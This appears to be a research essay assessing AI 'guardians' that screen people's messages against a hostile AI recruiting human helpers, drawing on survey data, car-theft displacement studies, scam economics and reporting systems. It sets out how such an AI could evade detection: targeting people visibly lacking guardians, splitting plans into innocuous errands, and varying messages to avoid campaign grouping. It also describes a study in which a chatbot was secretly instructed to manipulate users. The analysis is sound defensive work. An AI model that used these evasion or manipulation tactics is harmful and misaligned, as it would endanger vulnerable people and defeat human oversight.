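Lack of skill is a major barrier to using chatbots for only about 15 percent of American adults. Roughly half of adults never use a chatbot, and 29 percent of these non-users told the Pew Research Center that not knowing how was a major reason. Another 26 percent called it a minor one. Many of the people held back by lack of skill are old. Only 6 percent of Americans aged 65 and over are very or extremely confident in using a chatbot, compared with about three in ten of those under 30. Among the older group, 30 percent had heard nothing at all about chatbots.

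Older Americans are catching up with younger ones in using ChatGPT, at least in relative terms. According to the Pew Research Center, 4 percent of Americans aged 65 and over used it in 2023 and 19 percent did in 2026, while the share among those under 30 rose from 33 to 61 percent. The older group's rate therefore rose from about an eighth of the younger group's to nearly a third. The gap still grew from 29 to 42 percentage points, though it was even wider in 2025. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the change from 2025 to 2026 is less certain.

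A guardian should also take less skill to use than a chatbot, because it works in the background without being prompted. Its user only has to understand the warnings and leave it switched on. This part of the gap should shrink as people learn and products get easier to use.

Learning to use AI helps less when it performs poorly in a person's language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text to train on, even after adjusting for income and internet access. AI can improve quickly in a language when companies have enough text and customers. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for the recent growth in AI use in Asia. South Korea's rate rose by 6.4 percentage points to 37.1 percent, about twice the American increase. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness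 is not* recommends cheap, specialised AI adapted to local languages, which could include a scam filter.

The language barrier also hinders the attacker. If no AI writes good Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, a hostile AI will have trouble befriending a Chichewa speaker. The dangerous period begins when the best models can use a language well but the small, cheap models in most people's guardians cannot. A hostile AI could then write fluently to people whose guardians only partly understand the message.

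### Refusal

Most Americans who don't use chatbots have decided against them. Sixty percent of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent worried about what would happen to their personal information, and 45 percent did not trust chatbots to be accurate. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year, and 40 percent of non-users, or about a fifth of all American adults, said they were not at all likely to.

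Some of these people might still accept a guardian. A woman with no interest in chatbots may still want to protect her savings, and Branwen's great-aunt gladly let her daughter screen her calls. But privacy would be a bigger obstacle for guardians than for chatbots, because a chatbot sees only what its user types, while a guardian reads everything the user receives. About seven in ten American adults already expect AI to make their personal information less secure.

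Refusal may also be most common where people could easily get a guardian. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, but worry was high in Western countries. Americans under 30 use chatbots the most, yet 48 percent of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, a larger share than in any older age group.

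Connections, prices, skills and language performance all improve with time, even if some improve slowly. There is no similar reason to expect fewer people to refuse a guardian. Refusal could fall if guardians earn a good reputation, or rise if a guardian company is caught selling its customers' messages.

### A warning tested on people who already use AI

The best recent test of something like a guardian provides little evidence about the people most likely to go without one. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that points out manipulation during a chatbot conversation. They recruited 488 Americans through Prolific and had each ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing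 money towards risky investments.

DISARM interrupted 238 of the participants after the chatbot's third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a small tag under each manipulative reply, which they could click to see the phrase in question, the tactic behind it and the hidden motive it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without warnings. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how true they thought the belief was, from 0 to 100. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

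This is a large effect for a few labels, and nobody told the participants how to respond to them. But it is a best case, because DISARM did not have to detect the tactics. It took its labels from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which no real attacker would share. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it failed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two human raters was at most 0.11, while the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The warnings also reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice, which is the more relevant measure for recruitment.

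The sample leaves out most of the people who would probably lack a guardian. Forty-seven percent of participants were 35 or younger and nearly three-quarters were 45 or younger. Only 14 were over 65, too few to draw conclusions about that age group. More than half used AI daily or almost daily, about twice the share among American adults, and only about three people (0.6 percent) had never used it. Smith and colleagues had refined the interface through interviews with 12 people aged 22 to 35, all of whom had or were pursuing a degree. The interviewees ignored an early version with a detailed side panel because it was too much to read.

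DISARM might work better for a 75-year-old who has never used a chatbot, because she has less experience of how chatbots flatter and pressure people. Or it might work worse, if she finds the tags confusing or trusts the friendly chatbot over the label under its reply. The experiment can't show which is true. It also provides no evidence about people who would refuse a guardian, because everyone in it had volunteered to talk to an AI and nobody could turn the warnings off.

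Participants trusted AI assistants in general less after the experiment than before, whether or not they had seen the warnings. People who learn that an AI has manipulated them might want a guardian more, or they might refuse to use any AI, including a guardian.

### Are the people left out the ones who would say yes?

Suppose 10 percent of the example country has no guardian, and everyone else has one that never fails. If the 100 people who would say yes are as likely as anyone else to lack a guardian, 10 of them are exposed. If they are three times as likely, 30 are exposed. If they are half as likely, 5 are.

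This hardly affects a plan that needs one helper, which succeeds more than 99 percent of the time in all three cases. But by the Poisson calculation, the chance of success for a plan that needs ten rises from 3 percent when the average is five helpers to 54 percent when it is ten and nearly 100 percent when it is 30.

Age supports the low case, because most British money mules are under 30 and young people are the least likely to be left out. In the United States, 34 percent of adults under 30 never use a chatbot, compared with about 55 percent of older adults. Worldwide, 14 percent of people aged 15 to 24 are offline, compared with 26 percent of everyone else. If access to guardians follows the same pattern, young people will be a little more than half as likely as others to lack one. About eight of every 100 British mules would be exposed, rather than five, because 43 percent of them are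 30 or older.

The elderly also fit the low case, for the opposite reason. They would make up a large part of any coverage gap, but few mules and saboteurs are elderly. A gap made up mostly of older people would therefore be less dangerous than its size suggests, unless the recruiter poses as the police.

Young people who use AI heavily are the most likely to have a guardian, so on coverage alone they also belong in the low case. But having a guardian may protect them less. About one in five Americans under 30 turns to chatbots for emotional support, and some of them may side with the chatbot against the guardian. Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests that heavy users who trust AI a great deal may also believe a hostile AI more readily. Suppose five of the 100 would-be helpers have no guardian, and guardians miss 22 percent of the approaches to the other 95. (The 22 percent is the share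 of the belief shift that remained with DISARM, which is only a rough stand-in for the share of approaches guardians would miss.) The AI would gain five helpers who have no guardian and about 21 whose guardians missed the approach, so better guardians would help this group more than wider coverage.

Would-be helpers' need for money moves the estimate slightly towards the high case. Lower-income Americans are about 1.2 times as likely as the average adult to never use a chatbot. If all would-be helpers had low incomes and guardian use followed the same pattern, 12 would be exposed instead of 10. The difference would be larger in the early years of a rollout like Branwen's, when executives had guardians and unemployed people did not.

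Refusal could produce the high case by itself. About a quarter of the saboteurs in ICCT's data had a criminal record. If would-be helpers resembled them, and everyone with a record refused to let software read their messages, 26 of the 100 would be uncovered because they refused and another seven for ordinary reasons, for a total of 33. That is surely too high, since plenty of people with a record would welcome protection from fraud. But people who already make money illegally have an obvious reason to refuse, as does someone who sees a guardian as a threat to his relationship with an AI girlfriend. No one has surveyed such people about whether they would accept a guardian.

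Insiders, meaning people in sensitive jobs, probably fit the low case, because they tend to earn more and their employers can give them guardians. The evidence therefore favours the low case for the young, the old and insiders, slightly more than ten for the poor, and the high case for criminals and people attached to an AI. If a plan could use people from any of these groups, the total might be close to ten, the figure for a random gap.

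Would-be helpers will probably become more overrepresented among people without guardians as coverage grows. When half the population has no guardian, would-be helpers can be at most twice as likely as the average person to lack one, even if none of them has one. When few people lack guardians, would-be helpers can be many times as likely to be among them. Those few would also be mostly people who refuse a guardian, since people who lacked money, skill or a good model in their language would have one by then. In the example, stopping a five-helper plan requires about 98 percent coverage. If would-be helpers were ten times as likely as others to be in the remaining 2 percent, about 20 of the 100 would still have no guardian, as many as if 20 percent of the population, chosen at random, had none.

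## Does protecting some people send the attacker to the rest?

A visible burglar alarm may protect one house by sending the burglar to the house next door. Guardians could similarly leave people without one in more danger than if guardians did not exist. For this to happen, a hostile AI must be able to tell who has a guardian and switch easily to someone who doesn't. It must also have a limit on how many people it can approach, because otherwise it would gain nothing by skipping the protected ones.

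### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a hostile AI can approach only 1 million of the example country's 10 million people. Without guardians, it picks them at random, so each person has a 1 in 10 chance of being approached. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help, the AI gains ten helpers on average.

If 90 percent of the population has perfect guardians that the AI can see, the AI skips those 9 million people and approaches all of the remaining million. An unprotected person's chance of being approached rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. The AI still gains ten helpers, but they now all come from the unprotected group.

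If the AI could not see who had a guardian, it would waste nine out of ten approaches and gain one helper on average. An unprotected person's chance of being approached would stay at 1 in 10.

*K* is the number of people the AI can approach, and the other symbols are as before. When guardians are hidden, the expected number of helpers is *pK*(1 − *c*). When they are visible, it is *p* times the smaller of *K* and *N*(1 − *c*), the number of unprotected people.

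| Coverage | 1 million approaches, hidden guardians | 1 million approaches, visible guardians | Everyone approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

*Expected helpers in the example country, with guardians that never fail.*

At 90 percent coverage or more, an AI that can tell who has a guardian does as well with 1 million approaches as with 10 million, because 1 million are enough to reach every unprotected person. The earlier estimates of how much coverage is needed already assumed that the AI approached everybody, so displacement does not raise them. But because such an AI can spend all its approaches on unprotected people, its limited capacity is no reason to think those estimates are too pessimistic.

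Visible guardians could even leave the country worse off than having none, because an AI could use the lack of a guardian to find likely helpers. If would-be helpers are three times as likely as the average person to lack a guardian, an AI that approached the million unprotected people would gain 30 helpers. If guardians did not exist, approaching a million people would gain it ten. The difference matters less if the AI can already find likely helpers in some other way.

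### An AI that already writes to everyone

One objection is that an AI has no reason to ration its messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalised scam email at $0.002 to $0.004, so writing one for each of 10 million people would cost $20,000 to $40,000. An AI with that much money could write to everyone from the start, and guardians would not free it to target unprotected people more heavily. Those people would still be at greater risk than people with guardians, but their risk would not have increased.

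Conversation has become cheap too. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten AI models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, and also played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 percent). The conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each, so a short chat with everyone in the example country would cost about $150,000. This cost is more informative than the payment rate, which is weak evidence about real people because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture.

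Squire points out that a real scam would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Accounts could easily cost more than the conversations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations and found that a social media or dating profile set up with an identity document often cost $70 to $100. If each profile could approach 100 people before the platform closed it, reaching a million people would take 10,000 profiles and cost $700,000 to $1 million, compared with about $15,000 for the conversations.

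The time it takes to build trust used to be the clearest limit on how many people an attacker could pursue. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 percent of the staff did the messaging and trust-building. Because winning someone's trust takes weeks, the operators drop people who seem to have little money or little interest. AI may soon remove much of that limit. In a week-long trial with 22 participants, people complied with an AI agent's requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a human operator's. The trial was small, but it gives no reason to expect the limit to last.

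An AI that pays only for completed work spends nothing on people who refuse, so a small budget limits how many helpers it can hire more than how many people it can ask.

The risk of exposure is probably the main limit on how many people a hiding AI can approach. Any message might reach a police officer or someone who reports it, and a million strange job offers would be hard to keep secret. The AI might therefore approach only a few thousand people, even if messages cost almost nothing. It would have a strong reason to avoid people with guardians, especially if those guardians report suspicious offers.

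### Hidden and visible car trackers

LoJack, a radio tracker hidden inside a car, is an unusually good comparison because thieves in the United States could not see which cars had it, while thieves in Mexico knew roughly which ones did. When the owner reports a theft, the company or the police switch the tracker on remotely and follow its signal.

American cars carried no sign that they had LoJack, so a thief had to worry about every car. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compared auto theft with the spread of LoJack and found that theft fell for everyone in the area. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three units installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Auto theft in Boston fell by 50 percent after LoJack arrived, though other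 causes may have contributed.

In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models, but only in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compares the risk of theft before and after the programme began, using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and allowing for trends in each state. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, but thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent in states without LoJack, and by 156 percent in the nearest of those states. Thieves probably wanted particular models for their parts, since Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models.

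The programme still prevented about 119 thefts a year and added only 22 elsewhere, so about 18 percent of the reduction was displaced. But the 22 extra thefts fell on a group that had suffered only 42 a year. Even a little displacement can greatly increase the risk for a small group, and the group without guardians would also become small if coverage grew.

Hiding who was protected helped even within the Mexican programme. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves could not tell who had stopped paying. The reduction in theft was 51 percent in the first year and still 44 percent in the second, so people who stopped paying probably got some protection from those who continued.

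A hostile AI would have trouble telling who has a guardian if guardians blocked messages silently. The sender would see the same thing as when a person ignores a message, and most people ignore strangers. But a guardian that asks the sender for identification reveals that it is there. The hostile AI could also guess from a person's age or phone. Americans aged 65 and over are much less likely than those under 30 to use a chatbot, and if one phone maker switched on a guardian by default, the phone model would reveal who had it.

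Guardian owners may also want attackers to know about their protection. A badge reading "this account has a guardian" could spare its owner many approaches by sending attackers to somebody else. Companies that sell guardians would probably like the badge too, as free advertising. The badge may therefore help owners but harm people without guardians.

Hidden guardians would not necessarily deter a hostile AI the way LoJack deterred car thieves. A stolen car with LoJack could lead the police to the thief, and NBER reports that the arrest rate for such thefts was three times higher than for others. A guardian that only deletes a message does the AI almost no harm. Because the AI cannot tell who has a hidden guardian, it cannot shift its attempts to unprotected people, but it would approach fewer people only if contacting a guardian carried some risk.

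People have more reason to buy a hidden guardian than a hidden car tracker such as LoJack. LoJack did not make the owner's car less likely to be stolen, and owners and their insurers received less than 10 percent of its total benefit. A guardian blocks attacks on its owner even if nobody else knows the owner has one.

### Older cars without immobilisers

Engine immobilisers, which stop a thief from starting a car without its key, are an example of protection that spread gradually while the people without it were easy to spot. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, but most older cars never got one. Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, so thieves could guess which cars were unprotected.

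van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Their estimates imply that the theft risk fell by about 37 percent for cars with the device and rose by about 30 percent for cars without it. (The working paper gives these figures as 46 and 26 percent because it reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.) The rise for older cars is uncertain, and the true figure could be close to zero. The version published in 2016, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 percent after allowing for displacement.

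Theft seems to have shifted less to cars made just before immobilisers became standard than to older cars. The newer cars looked much like the protected ones, so thieves may have assumed they had immobilisers too. Van Ours and Vollaard could not confirm this, because they had no earlier theft rate for those cars. But the pattern suggests that people without a guardian are safer if they resemble people who have one.

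The device also seems to have deterred professional thieves less than joyriders. It reduced theft most among cheap cars, which joyriders often take. For executive cars, the estimated reduction was small and could have been due to chance. A hostile AI would be more like a professional who wants a particular car than like a joyrider.

Thieves' shift to older Dutch cars faded as owners scrapped those cars. The group of people without guardians will not disappear in the same way, because some of them will keep refusing one.

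### How easily do criminals switch?

Many criminals give up when a target becomes harder to attack. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that tested measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras and also looked for side effects. Displacement, meaning crime that shifts instead of stopping, appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected targets, in 27 percent. In the 13 studies with enough data to measure its size, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

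These percentages count observations consistent with displacement, not proven cases of it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, warns against treating the figures as absolute. Most studies looked only at nearby areas for a short time, so they would have missed a thief who moved to another city.

The review is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a hostile AI can switch targets more easily than a burglar can. A burglar who gives up one street has to learn another's layout, escape routes and watchful neighbours. An AI can write to a stranger in another country as easily as to one in the next street. It might have to learn another language or find a new pretext, but neither would take it long.

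When criminals can easily switch targets, protecting some can send them to others, as happened with payment cards. Britain switched to chip and PIN in the mid-2000s, and because a chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, criminals had more trouble using copied cards in British shops. They turned to using stolen card numbers online and over the phone, where nobody reads the chip, and took copied cards to countries whose shops still relied on the stripe. Losses from both kinds of fraud rose for several years, but displacement explains only part of the rise because online shopping was also growing quickly.

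The card criminals could rob the same cardholders by another route instead of finding new victims. Similarly, if a guardian reads email but cannot hear phone calls, a hostile AI could phone the person it protects. Displacement would then raise the leak rate among people with guardians rather than send the AI to people without them.

### Why scammers ignore most people

A criminal who can contact almost everyone may still pursue only a few people. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why fraudsters offering a share of stolen millions so often claim to be in a country that many people associate with this fraud. He argues that the first email takes almost no effort to send, but the correspondence afterwards takes a lot of work. A person who writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious wastes the scammer's time and pays nothing. An absurd story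 reduces this waste because it puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

Herley has no data on which emails succeed. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that the crude emails may come from novices who earn very little. This is a fair criticism of his explanation of the Nigerian story, but it does not affect his more general point about costs.

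Let *d* be the share of people who would yield a profit, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of an attempt that fails. Attacking everyone then pays only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1 percent of people are good targets, the gain from each success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. If only one person in 100,000 is a good target, the gain must be about 100,000 times that cost. At $20 per failed attempt, a figure Herley uses as an example, each success would have to bring in about $2 million. At 1.5 cents, the cost of one of Squire's conversations, it would have to bring in only about $1,500.

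Cheap AI conversation therefore makes it worthwhile to attack people whom human scammers would have left alone. Scammers also have less need for an absurd story. A plausible email will attract many people who later become suspicious, but talking to them now costs very little. Wary people may lose more protection than gullible people, whom scammers were already willing to pursue.

An attacker who cannot profit from attacking everyone can still choose the most promising targets. Herley imagines an attacker who, shown one good target and one bad one, picks out the good one 90 percent of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as they lose from a failure. If one person in ten is a good target, the most profitable strategy reaches 82 percent of the good targets. If only one in 100 is, it reaches 34 percent. So when good targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls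 about 24-fold. When good targets are already much rarer than that, a further tenfold fall in their number can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold.

Hidden guardians lower this density among all the people the attacker might approach. At 90 percent coverage, good targets become ten times rarer, and the attack may stop being profitable. Unprotected people then escape too, as Herley says that weak targets "get a free-ride" when there are too few of them to make an attack profitable. Visible guardians remove this benefit because the attacker can search only among unprotected people, where good targets are as common as before.

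*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm. An attacker may get into an occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts were worth. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who puts effort into each person must concentrate on a few valuable targets, so most people never see such an attack.

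This protection is weakening. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models let attackers tailor an attack to each user instead of using the same one on everybody. For example, an AI could now look up the dogs' names. Some of the attacks they demonstrated were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expected falling prices to change that.

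### One helper instead of many victims

A car thief or scammer needs many successes to make a living, but a hostile AI may need only one helper. In Mexico, preventing 119 thefts and causing 22 was an excellent result for car owners as a group. If the thefts had been recruitments, though, the 22 would have been more than enough for a plan that needed one helper.

An AI that needs only one helper doesn't have to make a profit on average. Herley notes that an attacker with infinite resources who placed infinite value on each success would attack everyone. No AI has infinite resources, but one that needs a helper to survive might place enormous value on finding one. A low density of potential helpers would then do little to discourage it.

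Cheap conversations also let an attacker afford a long search. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help, an attacker with $10,000 could try 500 people at $20 an attempt, with a 0.5 percent chance of finding a helper. At 1.5 cents an attempt, the same budget would cover about 660,000 conversations, and the chance would rise to 99.9 percent. These figures leave out accounts and other expenses, which could considerably reduce the number of conversations.

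The risk of exposure may matter more than money. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, and each approach has a 1 in 100,000 chance of recruiting a helper and the same chance of exposing the AI. The AI then has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a helper before anyone discovers it. If 90 percent of people had hidden guardians, each approach would be a tenth as likely to succeed but just as likely to expose the AI, so its overall chance would fall to 1 in 11. If the guardians were visible, the AI would approach only unprotected people, and its chance would stay at 1 in 2. Hiding guardians could therefore help a great deal even against a plan that needs only one helper, provided that the AI has to avoid discovery.

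Finding the right person is harder for a hostile AI than for an ordinary scammer. Herley argues that learning to recognise rare targets may take hundreds of examples, which an attacker can get only by first finding many such targets. An AI that wants one or two helpers will never have hundreds of examples of its own, though it could learn something from court records of other recruiters' cases. Learning to recognise who has a guardian would be much easier, because millions of people would have one and millions would not. The AI might therefore be able to avoid people with guardians even if it couldn't tell who would agree to help.

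### When the unprotected become worse off

Giving some people guardians puts the rest in more danger only if it leads the AI to approach more of them. If the AI posts a mass job advert that already reaches everyone, guardians don't add to the danger for the rest. If it needs an engineer at one particular power station, only engineers there who lack a guardian face added danger. The added danger is greatest when almost anyone could do the job, the AI can see or guess who has a guardian, and something limits how many people it can approach.

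This can happen even if the AI has capacity to spare, because it may stop once it has enough helpers. Without guardians, an AI that needs one helper and asks people one at a time would make about 100,000 approaches on average, reaching 1 percent of the example country. If 90 percent of people had visible guardians, it would make the same number of approaches but aim them all at the unprotected million, reaching 10 percent of them.

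Even partial displacement can do harm. In the example with 1 million approaches, 900,000 would have gone to people who now have guardians. If 18 percent of those moved to unprotected people, the same share as in Mexico, an unprotected person would get 2.6 times as many approaches as before. At 99 percent coverage, that person would get about 19 times as many. The increase per person grows with coverage because fewer people are left to share the displaced approaches.

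Most people without a guardian would still refuse to help a hostile AI, so the extra danger falls mainly on the few who might agree. This danger is probably greatest for people whom the AI would have to befriend over weeks or months. An AI can send everyone a job offer, but each long friendship occupies an account and gives friends and relatives more time to notice. If guardians protect most lonely people from such friendships, an AI that can tell who has a guardian will have more time for the lonely people who refused one.

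## Can protected people raise the alarm for everyone else?

Guardians could also protect people who don't have one, by reporting recruiters' messages to someone who can close the recruiters' accounts or warn the public. This is the best argument that partial coverage could be enough, but the reports help only if somebody acts on them before the hostile AI has the helpers it needs.

### How many reports would an attacker set off?

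Suppose again that 90 percent of the example country has a perfect guardian and that one person in 100,000 would agree to help. An AI that can't tell who has a guardian needs about a million approaches, on average, to gain one helper. About 900,000 of these approaches reach people with guardians. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a report, the authorities get about 900 reports for every helper the AI gains.

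Against a one-helper plan, the authorities would have to act long before the 900th report. If they can end the campaign after *k* reports, the AI will have gained *k*/900 helpers on average. Keeping the plan's chance of success below 5 percent requires an average below 0.051, so they must act by about the 46th report. For a five-helper plan, the limit is 1.97, so they could wait for about 1,770 reports.

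An AI that can pick out unprotected people needs to approach only about 100,000 of them to find each helper, and none of them has a guardian to report it. They could still report it themselves, but if one in 10,000 did, the AI would set off only about ten reports for each helper it found, and it would have a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before the first report. Guardians therefore make a far better alarm when the AI can't tell who has one.

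Decoys might help against an AI that can detect guardians. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia already runs thousands of AI bots that keep scammers talking and record their methods, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). Suppose 10,000 decoys passed for unprotected people and reported every approach. If an AI made 100,000 approaches to the million unprotected people, about 1,000 would reach decoys instead. Their reports would restore the alarm, provided that the AI couldn't learn to recognise decoys.

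### A reporting button in a large company

The reporting rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but a phishing study gives some idea of how often people report suspicious messages in practice. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of one large company for 15 months. The company sent them simulated phishing emails and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious.

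Employees who used computers a lot at work reported 22 percent of the simulated phishing emails, and those who rarely used them reported 10 percent. People who did repetitive work in a single specialised program had the lowest reporting rate, 7.6 percent, and were also the most likely to fall for phishing. They would have had to rely on their colleagues to raise the alarm. Even so, their reporting rate was 76 times the one in 1,000 assumed above.

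About 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 people in a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. They had to infer this because they never sent thousands of copies of an email at once.

About 68 percent of the reports were accurate, or 79 percent if reporting spam counts as correct. Besides the simulated emails, employees reported 7,191 others, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or newsletters. An automatic filter sorted most of these, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who heard from the company that their reports were correct reported more.

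In the last five months, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing. The researchers searched for similar emails and traced 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, or about 31 for each report. Many of those emails must have gone to people who reported nothing.

Companies are unusually well suited to such an alarm because one IT department can receive every report and block the sender for everyone. Phishing is also easier to recognise than recruitment, because an email asking for a password looks more suspicious than an offer of $20 to photograph a building.

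### Scam reporting across a whole country

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run a service for reporting suspicious emails since 2020. Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026) says that 55.7 million reports had led to the removal of 250,000 scams by June. Forwarding scam texts and calls to 7726 had led to the removal of another 40,600 by May, according to Which?'s *I'm a scams expert, and these are my tips for reporting scams*. Removing a scam website protects everyone who might have visited it, including people who never report scams.

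The email service received about 223 reports for each scam it removed, many more than the 46 allowed in the example. That average doesn't show how many reports it takes to trigger a removal, since many people report harmless emails or scams already removed. But the number of removals per report may be falling. The NCSC had counted 48 million reports and 237,000 removals by November 2025, so there was only about one removal for every 600 reports over the next seven months.

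Singapore provides the clearest evidence of spillover. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which the police gave several banks a list of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Scam cases fell by 14.4 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. We can't attribute the whole drop to reporting, because the country had also begun caning scammers, limited the number of SIM cards a person could hold and ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonators.

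In Australia, 86 percent of the 200,675 people who reported to the government's Scamwatch service in 2025 had lost no money. Guardians would mostly produce reports like these, which the National Anti-Scam Centre considers useful because they can reveal a scam before others fall for it. The centre's referrals led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam web addresses that year. Reported losses still rose by 7.8 percent, to A$2.18 billion. Warnings can prevent a lot of fraud, but enough attempts may still succeed for an AI that needs only one helper.

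Ukraine's chatbot for reporting Russian recruiters is the closest thing to an alarm against recruitment itself. It had received more than 18,000 reports by February 2026, up from 5,000 ten months earlier, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). People can also report in person. A few days after a talk at her school in the Ternopil region, a student told a police officer about a recruitment attempt, and the police prevented the crime and identified the handler.

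Yet according to the Ukrainian news site Most, the authorities prevented 84 of the more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism that the Security Service (SBU) recorded in 2026. That is at most 28 percent, even though Ukraine is at war and advertises its chatbot on billboards and television. Some of the 84 may have been prevented without tips from the public, since the SBU also has its own intelligence.

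### Why an alarm might go unheard

Most fraud victims in the United States don't go to the police. The Consumer Federation of America cites a 2017 survey in which about 14 percent of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission. Australians seem to report scams more often. Of those who experienced a scam, 71 percent were in contact with some authority about it, but that figure includes people whom the authority contacted first.

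Guardians could avoid much of this problem by reporting automatically. Their owners would also have less to be embarrassed about than someone who has just lost their savings. But automatic reports don't help when an unprotected target thinks the authorities already know. LB.ua describes a retired soldier whose Russian handlers had convinced him that he was working for the SBU. When officers detained him, he could not believe he had been working for Russia.

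Even if the reports arrive, someone has to notice them among the fraud reports. The Federal Trade Commission logged about 3 million of those in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). At the same rate per person, the example country would have about 88,000 fraud reports a year, and the 900 reports of recruitment would add only 1 percent.

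Guardians would also raise false alarms. If 9 million guardians each checked ten messages from strangers a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, they would send 900 false reports every day. The AI's entire search for one helper would trigger the same number of reports.

Few reports would mention AI, either. Sims, in *Security Matters* magazine, reports that British victims identified AI as a factor in 956 fraud reports in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before. The number is still tiny, probably because most victims can't tell when AI is involved.

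Lain and colleagues were able to group reports into campaigns because phishing emails from the same campaign resemble each other, but a hostile AI could write a million messages that don't. Investigators would then have to look for things that are harder to vary, such as the bank account used to pay the helpers or the address where parcels go. The Singapore trial is encouraging because it started from account numbers and account holders' details instead of the wording of messages.

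A plan split into harmless errands, as the JURIST commentary imagined, would be even harder to detect. If an AI hired four people to each photograph one side of an electrical substation, only someone who could see all four offers would notice the connection, and that would require guardians to report offers that looked innocent.

### Would the helpers give the plan away?

Helpers might expose the plan themselves, and the more there are, the likelier this becomes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how fast the risk grows. Say each of *N* conspirators has a small chance *q* of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so is

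*φ* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Grimes uses *φ* for the average number of exposures per year, so by the Poisson calculation the chance of at least one exposure within *t* years is 1 − 2.718<sup>−*tφ*</sup>.

He estimated *q* from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme at America's National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study that left black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from PRISM and assumes that 30,000 people kept the secret for six years. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure, and five helpers would have a 0.002 percent chance of exposing a plan within a year. Even with the highest estimate, from the FBI case, the five helpers' chance would be only about 0.12 percent.

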